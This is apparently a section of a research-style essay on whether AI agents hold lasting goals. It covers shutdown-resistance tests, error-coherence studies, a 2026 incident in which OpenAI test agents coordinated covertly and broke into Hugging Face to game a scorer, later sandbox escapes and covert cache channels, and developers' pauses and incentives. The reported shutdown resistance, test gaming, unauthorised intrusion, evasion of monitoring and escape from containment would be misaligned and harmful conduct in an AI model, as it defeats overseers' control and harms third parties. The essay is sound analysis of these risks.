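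Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities.

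The models' ranking stayed roughly the same from task to task, including one in which the environment sometimes replaced the model's action with a random one or interrupted the model with a passage from Wikipedia. This suggests that the ranking reflects a fairly general trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well short of what it could have built.

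A low score may reflect a competing goal rather than a lack of effort, though. Developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, and Everitt and colleagues note that such an aim could conflict with careful measuring. They tested only goals stated in the instructions, so their scores can't show whether a model has goals of its own. They also left out models that reason at length before acting, because those models kept making up the environment's replies. The leading agents of late 2026 do reason at length, so the scores are a poor guide to how diligent those agents are.

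*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines the agent's network as well as its behaviour. The researchers first tested whether the agent had the abilities the task required, since an agent that keeps failing may simply be incapable. The agent coped when they changed the environment without making the task harder, and when tasks involved an intermediate goal. It was less reliable on harder versions, and irrelevant features that resembled a goal affected its behaviour.

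This is some evidence that the agent doesn't rely on a table of stored moves, which would fail when the surroundings changed. Yet the irrelevant features shouldn't matter to a system that consistently aims at one outcome, so the agent seems to fall somewhere between the two. The researchers also tested whether they could find information about the goal in the network's internal activity before and after it reasoned. Such tests could reveal what an agent is aiming at before it acts. But a system may contain information about a goal without using it, like Shah's hypothetical machine that understands the future but only twitches.

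### Consistent preferences

If models had goals of their own, one might expect their preferences to be consistent with one another. *Utility Engineering* (2025) collected models' choices across a wide range of scenarios and tested whether a single utility function could describe them.

A simple test of whether a model's preferences are consistent asks it to choose between each pair of three outcomes. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A model that chose at random would therefore give circular answers a quarter of the time, while a perfectly consistent model never would. *Utility Engineering* reports that models' stated preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. It calls the result an emergent value system and suggests that changing a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to control it.

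The finding matters for Katja Grace's argument because the pressure towards coherence she describes applies only to systems that have something like preferences. But a stated preference is different from a goal. A man might rank fifty cities he would like to visit without contradicting himself, and still spend every holiday at home. Evidence that a model has a goal would have to show that its ranking predicts what it does when it has tools and a chance to change something.

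The consistency may also come from knowledge of how people answer. As a model gets better at predicting text, it will predict more accurately how a certain sort of person would answer, so its answers will contradict one another less often. Consistent answers therefore needn't mean that the model cares about any of the outcomes.

### Whether failures follow a pattern

Goals should also leave traces in a system's mistakes. If an agent is pursuing the wrong goal, its failures should tend in the same direction, whereas an agent with no stable goal should fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by splitting errors into bias, which is the consistent part, and variance, which is the part that changes when the same model attempts the same task again. In the textbook version,

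average squared error = bias² + variance,

and the incoherence of the errors is the share that comes from variance.

Suppose a house is worth £300,000. One model values it at £330,000 every time, while a second values it at £270,000 half the time and £330,000 the other half. Both are always wrong by £30,000. But the first model's errors are all bias, so their incoherence is 0, and the second's are all variance, so their incoherence is 1. Someone who wanted to inflate house prices would make errors like the first model's.

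In every task and leading model that Hägele and colleagues measured, failures became more incoherent as the model spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of a model's size depended on the experiment, and they think size alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence. The first result counts against the idea that long jobs bring out a steady, hidden aim in today's models, and when a long job goes wrong, it seems more likely that the model acted incoherently.

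A rare but deliberate betrayal would look like incoherence too. Suppose an agent steals from its user in one run out of 100, with theft scored as an error of 1 and honest work as 0. The average error is 0.01, so the squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099. By this measure, 99% of the error would count as random even if the agent planned the theft carefully.

Incoherence can also rise because a model has improved. If a new model cuts the average squared error from 10 to 2 but the variance only from 2 to 1.5, incoherence rises from 20% to 75%, even though the new model is less random. The results describe the mistakes that remain, so an agent that usually succeeds might still pursue its goal quite steadily when it does.

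### The shutdown tests

In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would let someone turn them off in the middle of a task. Its first account, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, starts from the old prediction that more intelligent AI would learn to prevent its own shutdown in order to finish its task. In the test, a model worked through a series of questions. Partway through, it learned that requesting the next question would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it still answered later questions.

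In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter and colleagues report more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. How often they did this varied greatly between models and depended on the wording of the instructions. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

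In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's shutdown test and concluded that the model resisted to complete what it took to be its main goal. When the team stated explicitly that complying with shutdown took priority, the model stopped resisting.

Clarifying which instruction takes priority is a good way to separate the explanations. Suppose a clerk has orders to finish some forms and also to leave when the bell rings. If she stays because she thinks the forms come first, she will leave once her manager tells her that the bell does, but the clarification should make less difference if she stays because she wants to be in the building. Gemini complied after the clarification, like a clerk who had thought the forms came first.

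Not everyone thinks "ambiguity" is the right word. One reader commenting on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggested that the model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals but not find this reason strong enough to override a clear instruction. If so, researchers should measure how strong the reason is and whether training on longer tasks strengthens it. Another commenter distinguished a narrow kind of self-preservation, which appears because shutdown would stop the model from finishing its current task, from a general kind, which would make the model preserve itself whenever it could. They thought the narrow kind could explain all of the results, though the results don't rule out the general kind. A member of Palisade's team has also attributed the behaviour largely to something like a drive to complete tasks, and said that Palisade never claimed to have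 found an overall will to survive.

A commenter under *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suspected that the two kinds aren't sharply distinct, and that the narrow one is a short-sighted form of the general one. Task length matters a great deal. A model answering a short quiz has a reason to avoid shutdown for a few minutes, but an agent running a department for five years would have one the whole time. Clear instructions would then have to keep working for all five years, in situations their writers didn't foresee.

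*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines how far these tests generalise. It grants that some leading systems appear to resist shutdown in some situations. Concluding that future systems will probably do the same unless people intervene requires a further inference, and a much larger one is needed to conclude that they will resist when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe. The paper questions whether the existing evidence can support that last claim, and observes that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models might well count against widespread resistance. A model that ignores an unexplained notice during a quiz might still stop if told it was about to cause a disaster.

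### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Each agent was supposed to attack a practice target through one particular flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and roughly 700 joined the break-in.

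Many of these agents had a task that no model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, such tasks made up 198 of the test's 898 tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

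METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents were trying to do. They soon worked out which codes to submit, but believed that the automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a code they had obtained the wrong way. So they looked for a general way to fool the scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

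The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the codes. Someone who assumed that they were trying to pass, and knew what they believed, would have predicted their behaviour much better than someone who knew only how the scoring really worked, who would have expected them to submit the codes and stop. This is goal-directed behaviour by Shah's definition, and it included steps that nobody had told the agents to take.

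OpenAI says instead that the agents looked online for solutions so that they could cheat. METR thinks this motive mattered less, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no proper solution. In either account, the agents broke into Hugging Face to pass the test. One of the main coordinating agents hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test's targets. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, although METR says it may have run out of its budget for the task.

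OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. OpenAI wanted to measure a skill, but the agents were trying to produce evidence that they had it, much as an agent asked to reserve a table might produce a confirmation email without making the reservation.

The impossible tasks and the imagined scorer explain why the agents cheated in this particular way, but training had prepared them to cheat. OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards in training for going outside the limits of their tasks. OpenAI had told one agent to make a social media post show a certain time, but the software it provided had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself extra powers over the computer, changed the time and received its reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that helped produce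 the main model in the incident. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI describing that model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work".

Training therefore seems to have left the agents with lasting tendencies to keep trying, look for ways around obstacles and ask other agents for help. A lasting tendency is different from a lasting goal. A stubborn lawyer may fight hard for one client this year and just as hard for the opposing side the next, without making either client's victory a lasting goal.

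In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software from its ordinary products. These results are preliminary and come from the company responsible, but they resemble what happened when Google DeepMind clarified its shutdown instructions.

METR's evidence also has limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR worried that their summaries were too charitable. METR could not question the main model. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents in the attack would have done something worse in other circumstances.

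Yudkowsky cited the incident in his dispute about coherence and training. The incident supports the claim that reward can produce systems that pursue an outcome through steps their developers never intended. It is weaker evidence that these systems pursue anything once the outcome no longer matters to a task.

### Goals that outlast a task

The agents in the incident tried to affect more than their own runs. METR describes agents that took part in experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn how to pass. Some set up programs to send information about the scorer to the message board after the agents had submitted their work and stopped running. The agent that founded the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, so that the newcomer could take over the research.

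Self-interest within a single task can't fully explain this, because some volunteers made real sacrifices, and METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers. But many of the volunteers had little to lose, since they believed that they had already spoiled their own chances or were near the end of their budgets, and other agents pressured them. One agent that still expected to pass removed its program shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its own task too great.

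OpenAI trains its models to work together using a tool designed for that purpose, and thinks the agents generalised from this training. Their shared aim was still to pass the test. A nurse who leaves notes for the night shift is preparing for what happens after she goes home, but she is still doing her job. The incident shows that a goal can spread from one agent's task to a group's and last for several days, but not that any agent had a goal unrelated to the test.

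A theorem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* helps explain why it is hard to tell long-term goals from short-term ones. If an agent's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the agent must score at least as high for goals about tomorrow's state as for goals about next week. Researchers therefore shouldn't have to wait years to find evidence of a long-term goal. But a high score for goals about tomorrow doesn't show that the agent has a longer-term goal. An agent that saves money today may be planning to retire in 30 years or just to buy a bicycle on Saturday.

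Researchers could test whether an agent has aims that outlast its task by cancelling the task. If the agent hid resources or copied its files during a job, they could tell it that nobody needed the result any more and see whether it gave up the resources and copies. Palisade's shutdown tests were similar, but they interrupted models before their tasks were finished, which gave the models a reason to resist that was limited to the task. Researchers could also train a goal into a model, without mentioning it in the instructions, and test whether the model still obeyed a clear order to accept shutdown.

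Most agents have also had few opportunities to pursue a project from one job to the next. An agent that doesn't remember its previous jobs would need somewhere to leave notes. OpenAI's agents had found a place to do this by May 2026 and used it until early July. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system they were using, which it says erased all their messages. OpenAI started new tests the next day, and by the evening of 8 July the new agents had built another message board without any notes from the old one. They had learned in training how to work around limits and find one another, but the particular projects on the new board came from the tests they were taking.

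## Whether builders could choose otherwise

OpenAI could have chosen to train its agents differently. If goals come from how people build AI and not from intelligence itself, a company could make only tools, or a predictor like Scientist AI, or agents that drop a job as soon as someone cancels it. But each company has to decide without knowing whether its competitors will hold back too.

### Why restraint tends to break down

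Imagine two firms that sell accounting software. If both sell only tools, each earns £10 million a year. If one switches to agents that do the whole job, it takes most of the other's customers and earns £15 million, while its rival earns £4 million. If both switch, they split the market again, but price cuts and the cost of accidents leave each with £8 million. Each firm earns more by switching whatever the other does, so both switch, and both end up £2 million worse off than if neither had.

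A firm that abstains for the sake of safety still loses its customers. Alec Harris expects the same competitive pressure to gradually make AI laboratories less cautious.

How much a single defector matters depends on the kind of harm. If agents mostly cause scattered accidents, having 19 careful developers out of 20 will prevent most of them. But if the danger is that one system seizes power, the twentieth developer's system may be enough, so restraint works only if every developer holds back. In that case, a developer who suspects that someone else has already defected has even less reason to hold back, because they would give up just as much and protect people less.

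Complete restraint is unlikely even if every developer is quite reliable. If there are 20 developers, and each abstains with a probability of 95% regardless of what the others do, the chance that all of them abstain is

0.95^20 ≈ 36%.

If each of 100 developers independently has a 95% chance of abstaining from building AI with goals, the chance that all of them abstain is 0.6%. For 20 developers to have a 90% chance of all abstaining, each would need about a 99.5% chance of abstaining. The chance that all abstain also falls over time. If each of 20 developers has a 95% chance of abstaining in any given year, independently of other developers and other years, the chance that all 20 abstain for five years is also 0.6%.

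### When developers' choices move together

This calculation assumes that developers decide independently, which is its weak point. They read the same news, buy similar chips and often answer to the same governments.

Say there is a 90% chance that governments pass and enforce a law against building certain agents, and that each developer then abstains with a probability of 99.9%. Without the law, each abstains with a probability of only 51%. A developer's overall chance of abstaining is still 95%, but the chance that all 20 abstain is now

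0.9 × 0.999^20 + 0.1 × 0.51^20 ≈ 88%.

In both examples, an average of one of the 20 developers defects. In the second, usually none do, but if the law fails, about ten build the agents at once. This is a great improvement if one defector is as dangerous as ten, but no improvement if the harm grows in proportion to the number of defectors.

A law can do this by changing what each developer gains. If the two accounting firms faced a fine of £6 million a year for selling agents, both would stay with tools. Each would earn £10 million by staying rather than £9 million by switching if its rival stayed, and £4 million rather than £2 million if its rival switched. There is some precedent for a law that depends on autonomy. The European Union's data-protection rules, which have applied since 2018, give people a right, with exceptions, to avoid decisions made solely by machines that have legal or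 similarly serious effects on them. Such a rule gives banks a reason to involve a person in loan decisions, but it doesn't restrict agents that write software.

A country's laws also apply only within its borders. If the 20 developers were split evenly between two countries, each with an independent 90% chance of passing the law, the chance that all 20 abstained would fall from 88% to 79%.

A shared supplier could have a similar effect. If every developer rented its chips from the same company, that company could turn away customers who were training agents. But it is much easier for a supplier to control how much computing developers get than to control what they build with it.

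Fear can get developers to act together faster than a law can, because a bad accident frightens everyone at once. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported in October 2026 that unauthorised actions by the models of OpenAI and its rivals, along with stark warnings from inside the industry, had brought the safety debate into the mainstream. However, developers also fear being unprepared for what others build. When OpenAI presented its stricter safety measures that August, its chief scientist, Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to advance and to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI", according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Such a fear can lead 20 developers to press ahead together as easily as it can lead them to stop.

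### One technology that countries gave up and one that they didn't

Countries have agreed to limit some technologies and kept to those limits. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans when scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Countries in the agreement also agreed not to trade CFCs with countries outside it, so a country gained little by staying out. Manufacturers found substitutes, so people did not have to give up refrigerators.

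Some producers later cheated on the CFC ban, but scientists could detect it in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The cheating did limited damage because the harm from CFCs depends on the total amount that people release.

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons was less successful. It provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, which the Russian government admitted only in 1992. Germs in a closed laboratory leave no trace in the atmosphere, and a single programme could have caused a catastrophe even if every other member complied.

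AI agents have something in common with both. Training a leading model takes a very large data centre, which is harder to hide than a laboratory. But an inspector who finds the data centre can't tell from outside whether the model trained there is a tool or an agent, or whether it has goals that would outlast a task. It is also unclear whether AI tools could replace agents as well as the new refrigerants replaced CFCs.

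### What it might cost to do without agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the policy research organisation RAND, estimates this cost by comparing two extreme futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people to work and do research. In Agent World, AI systems do both by themselves at least as well as people, and can multiply. Sytsma wanted to find the limits of what might happen, and expects the real future to be a mixture.

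Output in Agent World is

*Y* = *K*^α × [*A* × (*L* + ω*N*)]^(1 − α),

where *K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, *L* is the number of human workers, *N* is the number of AI agents and ω is how many people's work each agent does. Sytsma sets α at 0.35 and lets ω range from 1 to 10. At that value of α, agents that doubled the effective workforce would raise output by about 57% even without any new machines or ideas. In Tool World *N* is zero, so the workforce grows only as fast as the population. Agents also join the search for new ideas, which raises *A*, while tools only make human researchers more productive, by between 10% and 90%.

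He ran the model 1,000 times, because nobody knows the right values for many of its inputs.

| Scenario | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average size of the economy in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy ends up about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's, but a few runs with explosive growth pull that average up. At the median growth rates, Agent World's economy would be only about 65% larger after twenty years. In about 2% of runs, where agents are inefficient and computing is scarce, Tool World grows slightly faster.

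Sytsma acknowledges that much of the gap follows from how he defines the two worlds. He ties growth in Tool World to the human population and removes that limit in Agent World. He also assumes that the agents are safe and can perfectly replace human workers, and that the change causes no unrest or lasting unemployment. These assumptions make his figures something like an upper limit on what people would give up by keeping to tools.

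He then estimates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP, as a one-time sum, to make up for the lost growth. The lower figure is for a very cautious planner, who gives little weight to the small chance of a spectacular boom. For a society that valued avoiding a catastrophe at 100 years of its present GDP, keeping to tools would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. The required value rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the difference in growth continues after 2045.

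People who take the risk of human extinction seriously would consider that cheap, and Sytsma calls the threshold relatively modest. But people would have to give up the money for certain in exchange for a change in a probability that nobody can measure. The reward for hurrying is also large. Sytsma estimates that if agents could multiply a year sooner, the gain would typically be worth about 60% of a year's GDP, or 5% for each month.

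His model also describes a single economy without rivals, so it shows the growth lost to restraint only for the case where everyone holds back. A country that kept to tools while others built agents would lose the same growth and fall behind its rivals. It might gain very little safety, since other countries' agents could still cause a catastrophe.

In the model, annual growth is only marginally higher than in Tool World if agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but more than 25 percentage points higher by 2045 if they make up at least 90%. If this is right, the economic pressure will be strongest when people have handed nearly all the work of discovery to agents.

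These figures don't measure what people would lose by building AI without lasting goals. An agent that worked alone for a month but gave up its task when told to would still count as part of Agent World. If such agents could do nearly all the work that Sytsma's agents do, people could have most of the growth without building machines that resist giving up their goals. His comparison doesn't measure how much less capable those agents would be. A ban on all agents would give up a great deal to prevent something that a much narrower rule might prevent.

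### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers still want developers to stop short of full autonomy. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people increase as people give agents more control. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year.

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" arranges AI systems on a scale of five levels. At the first level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths the programmers wrote. At the third, it chooses which tools to use and how, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code, and the paper classifies the system as being in control.

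The argument rests on a review of 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can be more helpful and save more time, but many of the risks grow too. An inaccurate model that only answers a question produces one wrong answer, while an inaccurate agent may take ten further steps based on its mistake. An agent that can use its owner's bank account for shopping can also empty the account. Steps that look safe one at a time may combine into something harmful. At lower levels of autonomy, developers can limit this by controlling which code a system can run, but a system that writes its own code can open gaps they didn't foresee.

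Mitchell and colleagues find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and prefer systems that leave people some control, so that someone can still say no. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by checking one warning system against another.

The RAND figures are a natural reply to that last claim, because an economy several times as large would be a clear benefit. But Sytsma gets those figures by assuming that the agents are safe, which Mitchell and colleagues doubt. His work shows why people will want fully autonomous agents, but gives no reason to think they can have them safely. Mitchell and colleagues also discuss the hope that broadly human-level AI would help to solve problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that people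 should still keep some control over such AI if they build it.

A better objection is that full autonomy adds little over partial autonomy where a few human checks are enough. Those checks take time, but not much if a person approves only the steps that are hard to undo, like the bookkeeper's payments. Full autonomy adds much more in work that is too fast or too complicated for a person to judge, and human approval may not protect anyone there.

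The top level would also be difficult to define in law. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate it with a short program that creates code from a user's request and runs it. Any coding agent does this, so a ban based on their example would cover some of the most popular AI products on sale. But they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and a coding agent confined to one folder on one computer might stay within its constraints. If each company could set its own constraints, a ban based on this definition might cover hardly any products.

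Autonomy is easier to observe than goals. An inspector can check whether a person must approve a system's actions, but nobody has a reliable test for whether the system has a goal that outlasts its task. A rule against autonomy would miss some of the danger, since a supervised system could still have such a goal, and it would also forbid some harmless programs that run unattended.

### The pauses of 2026

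OpenAI held back several times in 2026 though no law required it to, so the year provides limited evidence of what a developer will give up.

| Measure | What OpenAI limited | How long it lasted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause after the Hugging Face incident | Research runs in which leading models could run code or use tools, and some training for release | Two weeks for the training | OpenAI prepared GPT-6 Astra for release |
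| September pause | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Training without live internet | What agents can reach during training | Since 1 October, and still in force on 18 November | Agents kept their tools in an offline copy of the web |
| Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra | The release of one model | Still in force on 18 November | OpenAI went on to develop GPT-6.2 Astra |

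After the July break-in, OpenAI restricted its models' agency as well as the speed of its research. It stopped research runs in which its leading models could execute code, and paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In August it said that its new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued.

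Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for the release but did not make the model less of an agent.

The September pause came closest to limiting agency itself. On 20 September, an agent in training had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. Its search tool returned useless results, so it tried to reach other search engines and failed. It then guessed that the question came from a published test, downloaded the test from the stored copy and searched it for the answer. It also found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then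 decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the pause was the company's second in three months. OpenAI also permanently stopped training the model involved. Abandoning a model shows more restraint than delaying it, because the company loses whatever it spent on it. IANS reports that the training had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour, so a developer who wants different behaviour may have to do more than score it correctly.

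The ban on tool use ended quickly. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October. From then on, OpenAI cut its most capable models off from the live internet during training, but it still trained them as agents. They kept their browsers, code environments and other tools, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that OpenAI built for them to practise in. OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep training them this way, because many of its models are meant for products that browse and use apps on a customer's behalf.

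Limiting what agents can reach could still make them much less dangerous, but the limit may be hard to maintain. When OpenAI had teams of agents test the new barriers, the agents found ways out of the virtual machines meant to contain them. They also passed messages by changing data in a processor's memory cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and found no easy way for the agents to have reached the internet without its monitors noticing.

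GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of restraint in releasing models. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and accepts that its requirements slow its releases. Such a delay protects customers from one model but doesn't change what the company is trying to make.

OpenAI, a leading developer, twice stopped work that it valued, to its own disadvantage, which counts against the idea that competition makes any restraint impossible. However, it acted only after its agents had already got out, and an 11-day pause is a much smaller sacrifice than a lasting decision to sell only tools. The company also decides for itself when to relax the rules. It intends to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget notes that it hasn't explained what those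 safeguards would be.

Outsiders could check only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but they had not verified the repairs. A competitor deciding whether to hold back too would have had to trust OpenAI's statement about the repairs.
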